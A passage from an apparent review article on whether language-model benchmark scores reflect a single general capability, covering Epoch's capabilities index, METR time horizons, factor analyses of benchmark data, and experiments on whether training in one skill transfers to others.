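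Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Epoch estimates all three from the scores. This lets it compare models that took different sets of benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model M scores 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. M's capability then equals the difficulty of the easier benchmark and is 20 points below that of the harder one, because 1/(1 + e²) is 12%. Model N has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so N is 20 points above M. The comparison works only if both benchmarks measure the same thing. If the easier one tests reading and the harder one tests mathematics, the 20 points mean very little.

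With real data, Epoch uses a Bayesian method that estimates a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark at the same time. It publishes the average of each model's range and a 90% interval. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% contain little information about its capability. Epoch doesn't use a model's release date, computation or developer.

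The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every slope, would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5 is not 15% more capable in any useful sense, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20. Differences in score do have a fixed meaning within the formula. On WeirdML, a gain of 10 points always multiplies the odds (the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by e^0.8, or 2.2, whether the model started at 110 or 140.

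These are some of the published values. Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive, so they shift slightly between editions.

| Model | Release | Index | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
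| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models took the top places later that year. Hong also tested these two and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index compares models with one another, so even the highest score doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job.

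### What the formula takes for granted

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes a single number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They chose it because it was the simplest approach and they wanted to see whether it would work.

The formula assumes the ranking claim by giving every benchmark a positive slope. It therefore predicts that the model with the higher capability will score higher on every benchmark, and it treats any reversal as noise. The calculation would also produce one number per model even if the models had several unrelated skills. The evidence for or against a single scale is how closely the predicted scores match the real ones.

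Ho and colleagues fitted an earlier version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is good support for the prediction claim, although matching scores already used to fit a formula is easier than forecasting new ones.

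Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies train their models for different purposes.

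The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice, though the questions would be the same. Ho and colleagues suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field.

Epoch AI also publishes scores for separate subjects to show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. As described in *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark but recalculates a model's capability using, for example, only its mathematics scores. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with 160 overall. If a single scale fully described capability, each model would get the same score in every subject, apart from random error.

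### METR's scale of task length

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to language models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The method resembles Epoch's, except that METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, using the human working time.

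METR's original estimates, from 2025, put GPT-2 at about two seconds and GPT-3 at about nine, a gain of a little over two doublings. But a task that takes a person a few seconds is usually a single step, such as choosing the right file to open. The estimates have little to do with the translation, factual knowledge and news writing on which GPT-3 improved so much, so they place the two models on a scale of software work rather than general intelligence. In May 2026, METR also called estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long.

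Ho and colleagues compared the two scales using the models that had both scores. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. On their original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Epoch AI confirms that the index does not include METR's tests, so the agreement does not come from counting the same results twice.

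The agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence for a common ability than it seems, because both have risen with each generation of models. A stricter test would adjust both for release date before comparing them.

### A second dimension called "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and its listed weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, that share would imply a correlation of a little under 0.5.

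Epoch then compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. These were the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
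| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if, for its general level, it is better at long practical tasks than at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models had the five highest scores, and OpenAI models, including GPT-5, had the five lowest. The component got its name because a colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude".

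The statistics alone are weak evidence for a second dimension. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap using the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look more orderly than they are. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, it could also strengthen the Claude pattern. Ho and colleagues' prediction errors also support a second dimension, but they come from essentially the same data. The best reason to take the second component seriously is that it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, in which a model plans and carries out programming work over many steps.

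### Deep or contingent?

Epoch's analysis offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. This corresponds to a strong form of the common-cause claim. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. This resembles the case of the imaginary developer who bought equal amounts of three kinds of training text.

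Benchmark scores would look much the same whether a system's ability was narrow or broad. AlphaGo's ability was narrow, since it played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models had broader ability, and overtook specialised systems on many language tests after training on ordinary web text.

Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as a little evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training material, which would be strange if one ability governed everything. But training on this material might still improve many other skills.

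Any lasting difference between developers' models would refute the deep view as Epoch defines it, because it would show that developers can do more than raise one ability. A weaker version could still be true, in which a general ability explains most of the differences between models and special training adds other strengths. The Claude pattern is consistent with that version. Psychologists made a similar compromise when they combined a general factor with group factors.

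The distinction matters for forecasts because, if abilities are largely independent, developers must pay to improve each benchmark score separately, and broad progress will last only as long as they can fund it. Epoch suggests testing this with a new benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for it, and tests that leading models fail tend to attract more attention than tests they pass. Training experiments avoid these difficulties by controlling what a model learns.

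### Krakauer's study of change over time

If developers have begun to specialise, the general component should have become weaker. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, believes it has. His paper *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collects published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available.

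The main analysis uses 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school-level word problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The first component explains 90% of the variance.

Part of this reflects progress, since newer models do better on everything. To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept the differences from the line. The average correlation between these differences was 0.71, and the first component's share fell to 77%. For five tests that all correlate at 0.71, the formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, which is also 77%. So a model that is good at mathematics for its release date tends to be good at programming and science too. Kearns's adjustment for size likewise shrank the general factor without eliminating it.

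Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four benchmarks. An eigenvalue is the variance of a component, and a common rule of thumb is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1. The last column corrects an error in the published figures.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue (published) | Second eigenvalue (corrected) |
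|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models have become more specialised, as developers adopted long chains of reasoning, new designs and external tools.

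### Did the general factor really decline?

The error in the eigenvalues is easiest to see in the last period. Four standardised tests have a total variance of 4, so their eigenvalues must add up to 4. But Krakauer reports a first eigenvalue of about 3.4, 1.8 times the second, and the two add up to 5.3. The software probably divided by the number of models, n, when standardising the scores, but by n − 1 when calculating the variance. This multiplies every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1), an increase of a third when n is 4. An appendix to the paper gives correct values for the two middle periods.

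The error does not affect the percentages in the table, because it inflates every eigenvalue equally. After correction, the second eigenvalue is still above 1 for the last period but falls below 1 for the first, so one of the two apparent cases of a second factor disappears.

The last period has only four models, which is a bigger problem. Even if four tests had nothing in common, chance correlations among four models would give the first component about 60% of the variance on average (assuming normally distributed scores). The observed 64% is therefore almost no evidence about the strength of the general factor. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

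The fall from 92% to 80% between the two middle periods has a firmer basis, but specialisation is not the only possible cause. Suppose that each test score is the sum of a general ability with variance V and a specific skill with variance S. The correlation between any two tests is then

V / (V + S)

A correlation of 0.90 means that V is nine times S, and a correlation of 0.73 means that V is 2.7 times S. So if the standard deviation of general ability shrank by 45% while the specific skills varied as much as before, the first component's share of the variance would fall from 92% to 80% without any increase in specialisation.

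Such a narrowing is plausible. The earlier period lasted over a year and included models as different as Llama 2 and GPT-4, while the later one lasted six months. On the five-benchmark set, the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for differences at the top. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball but predicts success much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

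Krakauer also added the models one at a time, in order of release, and repeated the analysis at each step. On four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout, peaked at 95.5% in early 2024, and ended at 93.3%. Krakauer argues that including the older models obscures the later decline. That is possible, because a sample covering several years mainly reflects general progress, but the evidence for a decline then comes from groups of only seven or eight models. Krakauer also compared the results with randomly shuffled data and found no significant second component in any sample large enough to test.

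Krakauer also inferred that models gain some skills at the expense of others, because after the first component was removed from the five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24 and seven were negative. The negative average has a simpler explanation in arithmetic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so once it is removed, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero. If each remainder has the same variance, the average correlation must be about −1/4.

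Two of the remaining correlations, between MATH and graduate science (0.59) and between the school-level problems and programming exercises (0.53), may indicate two group factors. But when Krakauer removed only the time trend, all ten correlations were positive, so there was no sign that a model had to be worse at one thing to be better at another.

### Why published shares differ so much

The shares in these studies and the earlier factor analyses measure different quantities, because each share depends on the tests and models used and on what the researchers removed before calculating it.

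| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first dimension | What affects the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Recent models with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% | Tests range from mathematics to video and computer use |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks from one collection | 62%, or 49% after adjusting for size | Size accounts for part of the common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | A separate factor takes some of the variance in knowledge and reading |
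| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Popular benchmarks measure similar things |
| Krakauer, trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% | General progress over time no longer counts |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% | Few tests, and models trained with very different amounts of computation |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 85% | Nearly all the tests are MMLU subjects |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Few tests, and general progress counts |
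| Krakauer, four benchmarks | 22 | 4 | 93% | As above, without the graduate science test |

The number of tests explains only part of the range. If the average correlation between tests were 0.5, the first component would explain 60% of the variance with five tests and 51% with 39. The variety of the tests and the spread of the models probably matter more. A researcher could raise the figure by choosing a few similar tests and including models from several years, or lower it by testing recent models of similar strength on programming, video and robotics.

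### When leading models change places

The ranking claim has many exceptions among the leading models of late 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 71.0% | 44.8% |
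| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |

The mathematics scores come from OpenAI's announcement, as reported by the software company Vellum. The Humanity's Last Exam scores come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the chart-reading scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. FrontierMath Tier 4 has only about 40 problems, so GPT-6 Astra's lead there is about four problems. The other two gaps come from different tests run with different software around the models, but each company's table includes a result that favours its competitor, so selective reporting is a less likely explanation.

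Even indexes meant to measure general capability disagreed. On one version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 with 65.7, according to noze. On a later version, the two models tied at 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra was first, fourth or joint first that September, depending on which tests an index included and how it weighted them.

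OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, an article on a Polish technology site, compares them with Claude Fable 5.2:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 78.3% | 73.0% | 72.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 77.1% | 68.0% | 73.3% |
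| AutomationBench (business processes) | 52.4% | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | 15.0% | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| BenchCAD (3D parts from drawings) | 82.5% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| FrontierCode (changing existing code) | 44.2% | 43.8% | 45.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on four tests and trails it by little more than a point on the other two, a difference that could be chance. Sol is about 10 points worse than Fable 5.2 at business processes and 3D parts but better at legal work.

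Some of these differences depend on the test procedure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam covers all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covers 113. On the legal test, work with one material error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. Such a strict rule can turn a modest difference in reliability into a large one in scores, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic.

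Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar unevenness in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, but judged it bad at software engineering. The benchmark averages only 19 tasks per field, so its results for any one field are uncertain.

Even if a single number predicts scores well, we should expect some reversals between closely matched models. Suppose two models are 2 points apart on Epoch's index and both score around 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts a lead of 5 percentage points for the stronger model. If factors the index doesn't capture make each score vary independently with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the weaker model will win about 30% of the time. If the models are 10 points apart on the index, it will win less than 1% of the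 time. So a scale can be a poor guide to which of two current leaders is better at a given task even if it ranks successive generations correctly on nearly every test, as it would have ranked GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the tests OpenAI scored for both.

What the index ignores may be luck or a real difference in skill. A lasting difference should reappear on other tests of the same kind and in later versions of the model, as the Claude pattern did across several releases. Fable 5.1's weakness at reading charts did not last. Less than three months after its release, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on the chart-reading test, a gain of 28.6 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose 8.6 points, from 65.6% to 74.2%, using Anthropic's own test of Fable 5.1 for the earlier figure. The newer model did better on both tests but by very different amounts, a pattern also seen between GPT-2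 and GPT-3.

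## Whether training in one skill improves others, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 improved at both chart reading and academic questions, but readers can't tell from published scores whether one improvement caused the other or Anthropic trained the model for each. Researchers can study such questions with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They train copies of one model on different subjects, then give every copy the same tests. These experiments have found real transfer between skills, but its size and even its direction vary with the starting model. Some of the apparent transfer comes from learning how to present an answer.

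### What an experiment adds to a correlation

A training experiment produces a real version of the imaginary model T, which got extra text in arithmetic alone. If the starting model and training method stay the same, any change in the reading score after arithmetic training must come from that training or from random variation between runs.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 18 public models with the earlier models that developers had trained further to make them. On average, the extra training raised scores by 2.9 points in the subjects it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points in others. Results varied widely, even between sizes of the same coding model. The version with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while the version with 14 billion gained about 25 points in both. The 18 models also differed in their data and training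 methods, so it is hard to tell what caused these results.

In their own experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems of one kind: mathematics, programming, or questions that require specialist knowledge. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered other scores by an average of 1.8. It improved programming but hurt results on knowledge tests in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Training on knowledge questions raised mathematics scores but lowered scores on the knowledge tests.

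Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread only between tasks that require similar reasoning. They think this holds regardless of the starting model, because a second model also gained about 5 points more in mathematics than elsewhere. But that model's scores outside mathematics rose by a statistically significant 1.4 points, whereas the same training lowered the first model's.

### Mathematics: practice or imitation

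Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the better answers more probable. A common version of the method gives each answer an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (mark − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The alternative is imitation, in which the model learns to predict worked answers, usually written by a stronger model.

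Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods using only mathematics problems. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For imitation, they used a larger Qwen model's worked answers and kept only those with the right result. These are the percentage scores before and after training:

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
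|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
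| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score. Imitation raised the scores in mathematics, science and planning but lowered the other six. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 public models.

However, some of these scores are too low to measure skill. GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA in 2019, and a 2025 model with nine times as many parameters surely isn't worse at reading. The scoring rules differ, but a score of 10 suggests that the newer model often failed to answer in the expected form. HaluEval in its usual version consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score higher than 2.3%. Huan and colleagues' summary measure makes the problem worse because it uses percentage gains. CoQA's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as 182%, and CoQA accounts for 88% of the total gain on the last four tests. The gains of 15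 points in science and 11 in programming are better evidence of transfer, since the model already did reasonably well at both.

Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation disturbs the network more than reinforcement learning does. They measured how far each method shifted the network's internal activity, and on mathematics questions the shift after imitation was more than twice as large. This measure doesn't explain the worst losses, however. On the last four tests in the table, the shifts were nearly equal (38.2 after imitation and 36.9 after reinforcement learning), but the average scores were 21.1 and 53.2.

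Later experiments weaken the contrast between the methods. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that imitation often lowered scores in other subjects at first but raised them if training continued, so stopping early could make it look harmful. Training on carefully checked worked answers helped consistently, while training on poor ones did broad damage. The models became less safe even when their reasoning improved across subjects.

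*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did but improved them only slightly, so there was little transfer.

### Transfer between kinds of reasoning

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of two Qwen models on 3,000 problems from each of six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily when the training came from another field. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program does without running it) improved much less unless the model trained on problems of the same kind.

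Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on what the models had learned before the experiment. Qwen's training text contained a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, so a little practice in any field may have been enough to bring out skills it already had. In support, they cite other researchers' finding that Qwen's mathematics scores improved even with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers. For less familiar tasks, the model had to learn something new. Difficulty also mattered, as training in other fields helped with school competition problems but helped much less with harder competition problems.

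In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The base version had learned mainly to predict text, and the instruct version had also learned to follow instructions. The table gives some results as percentages. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the model works out who is lying, and in zebra puzzles it uses clues to match people with houses, pets and so on.

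| Version and extra training | Competition mathematics | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, none | 56.4 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, mathematics | 76.0 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base, programming | 50.8 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| Instruct, none | 69.0 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruct, mathematics | 72.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| Instruct, programming | 72.0 | 17.6 | 32.1 |

Mathematics training and programming training each greatly raised the base version's score on zebra puzzles, but probably by teaching it to follow the instructions and set out its answer rather than to solve puzzles. The instruct version scored 31.5% before any extra training and hardly changed afterwards. The knights and knaves results are more convincing evidence of transfer, because mathematics training raised the scores of both versions.

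The way a model formats its answers can also produce false evidence against transfer. Li and colleagues trained the base version on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its score on one programming test fell from 70.1% to 23.8%, while the instruct version lost only 3 points. The game probably did not erase most of the base version's knowledge of programming. When Li and colleagues examined the base version's answers after programming training, they found that it had picked up rigid formatting habits that made its answers to other questions hard to extract.

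Researchers disagree on whether training on mathematics improves other skills. In the small-model experiments in *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), mathematics was among the subjects that helped others least. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of mathematics raised them by 5.0. By contrast, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that mathematics helped every other subject, with a gain of 25.9 points in general reasoning, but was the hardest subject to improve by training on something else. That work used statistical bounds on accuracy instead of ordinary scores, and a different set of subjects. If the most useful subject changes from one experiment to the next, a model can't have a single general ability that training on any subject improves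 equally.

### Why the same lesson helps one model and harms another

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes giving the same mathematics training to Qwen3 and to Gemma-3, an open model from Google. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

A little calculus shows how this can happen. For each skill, the gradient lists how quickly the model's error would rise if each parameter increased. Training in mathematics moves the parameters a small step η in the direction opposite to the mathematics gradient. As Yang and colleagues explain, the error on another skill then changes by approximately

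−η × (mathematics gradient · other skill's gradient)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a network has only two parameters, η is 0.01, and the gradient for mathematics is (3, 4):

| Skill | Gradient | Product with mathematics gradient | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | (3, 4) | 25 | −0.25 |
| Programming | (4, 3) | 24 | −0.24 |
| Translation | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
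| Conversation | (−4, −3) | −24 | +0.24 |

Every skill uses both parameters, but training in mathematics improves programming, has no effect on translation and worsens conversation. Training one skill therefore doesn't necessarily improve others that share its network. The gradients also depend on the parameters' current values, so the same training can have different effects on Qwen3 and Gemma-3, or on one model at different stages of training.

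Yang and colleagues used this idea to decide which subject a model should practise next. Their method favours subjects in which the model is currently learning and whose gradients point in similar directions to the other subjects' gradients. It raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method that considers only how much the model is learning. The similarities between subjects were small in absolute terms. This could mean that the skills are mostly separate, or that the gradient estimates were noisy, since random errors push the measured similarity towards zero.

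### Code in the training text

All these experiments began with models already trained on huge amounts of text. A more thorough test is to train models from scratch with different amounts of computer code. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), by Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with training on text alone, adding code raised programming scores twelvefold, scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, and general knowledge scores by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would take a score of 50 to about 54.

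An experiment that adds code to a model's training data must either replace some of the text, so the model reads less ordinary language, or train the model for longer. Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen tried both designs in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks that require highly structured answers, but it could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, the forms of words or knowledge of the world.

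Training on code therefore improves some other skills too, though far less than it improves programming. This pattern resembles a group factor for structured tasks more than a general factor, because a general ability should not make a model worse at grammar as it gets better at mathematics. Some skills could still have declined because they compete for limited capacity, which would matter less in a larger model.

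### Conversation and writing

People preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics and programming, but not in personal writing. OpenAI had changed several things between the two models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) held more of these things fixed. They used the same algorithm to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, some on competition mathematics and others on open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer. For chat, a second network, trained on people's preferences, scored the whole reply. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the model's reply to one from an early version of GPT-4.

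| Training | Competition mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, preference scores | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Chat, preference scores | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, preference scores | 78.6 | 81.1 | 76.6 |

Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, and both kinds of training raised programming scores by about 24 points. In mathematics, at least, part of the gain came from better reasoning. Yin and colleagues classified the mistakes on the competition problems and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while badly formatted answers had been rare from the start.

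This is the best evidence here for broad transfer, but the chat training also involved some reasoning. The requests covered several subjects, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the network scoring the replies may favour correct arguments. Training on only 1,000 prompts also produced most of the gain in mathematics and programming, which fits Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that practice brings out skills a Qwen model already has.

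The last column is evidence against a single ability. The copy trained on mathematics with checked answers and the copy trained on chat score nearly the same in mathematics and programming, but differ by 15 points on open-ended requests. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for the length and layout of the replies. These two copies are real counterparts to the imaginary models S and T, and they show that a developer can raise one skill a long way without raising the others.

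Answering requests well is only part of writing, as was GPT-3's ability to produce news articles that readers took for human work. A good test of prose would also look at style, and at whether a model asked for ten stories writes ten different ones. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human preferences made a model's outputs less varied than imitation did. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics. Their trained model with 7 billion parameters beat its starting model when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the lead disappeared at 64 attempts. Training had made the smaller model's good solutions more frequent without widening the range of problems it could eventually solve. The 32-billion-parameter version kept its lead.

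*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on writing. It gave models five creative tasks, including completing metaphors and writing short stories, and scored the novelty and variety of the results. Switching on the reasoning mode of ten models raised their scores by 0.34 times the standard deviation of the changes. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised scores by 1.40 on the same measure. Reasoning before writing therefore seems to help a little. But the effect of reasoning training on prose remains unclear, because the study tested switching on a mode rather than training a model to reason, and scored novelty and variety rather than quality.

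### One creativity factor across 83 models

Beaty and colleagues also asked whether creativity in language models is one ability. They tested 83 models on 67 sets of tasks and combined the results into six scores per model, for brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance, and its loadings ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. The leading models still varied by field. Kimi K2.5, for example, ranked first in problem solving but outside the top five in every other field.

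Combining the tests makes the factor look stronger. Suppose there are 66 tests, every pair of which correlates at only 0.24. The first component explains (1 + 65 × 0.24)/66, or 25%, of the variance. Now suppose a researcher averages the tests in six groups of eleven. Much of what is specific to each test cancels out, and the correlation between two averages is

0.24 / [(1 + 10 × 0.24)/11] = 0.78

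The first component of the six averages then explains (1 + 5 × 0.78)/6, or about 81%, of their variance. So the published figure is compatible with quite weak correlations between individual tests, although it does show that a model's average in one creative field predicts its average in another well.

To check that the factor was not just reasoning ability, Beaty and colleagues removed whatever each creative score shared with a test of letter analogies. The test used shuffled alphabets so that models could not rely on memorised patterns. The factor remained, and the consistency of the six scores, measured by Cronbach's alpha, fell only from 0.96 to 0.91. With six scores, that corresponds to a fall in their average correlation from about 0.8 to 0.63.

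The control is useful but limited, because one short test can't capture everything that makes a model generally capable. The analogy test correlated at only 0.55 with overall creativity, so the two share about 30% of their variance. Overall creativity also correlated at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge and at 0.69 with total number of parameters, among the models for which these figures were available.

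Beaty and colleagues found that scores on different creative tasks were more closely correlated among models than among people. This may be because the models differ so much in size and age, whereas the people were all adults with ordinary brains. They did not train a model to write stories and then test its jokes, so the correlation doesn't show that training in one skill improves the other. If developers who train their models on more fiction also train them on more jokes, scores for stories and humour will rise together even if neither skill helps the other.

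### Shared habits and purchased skills

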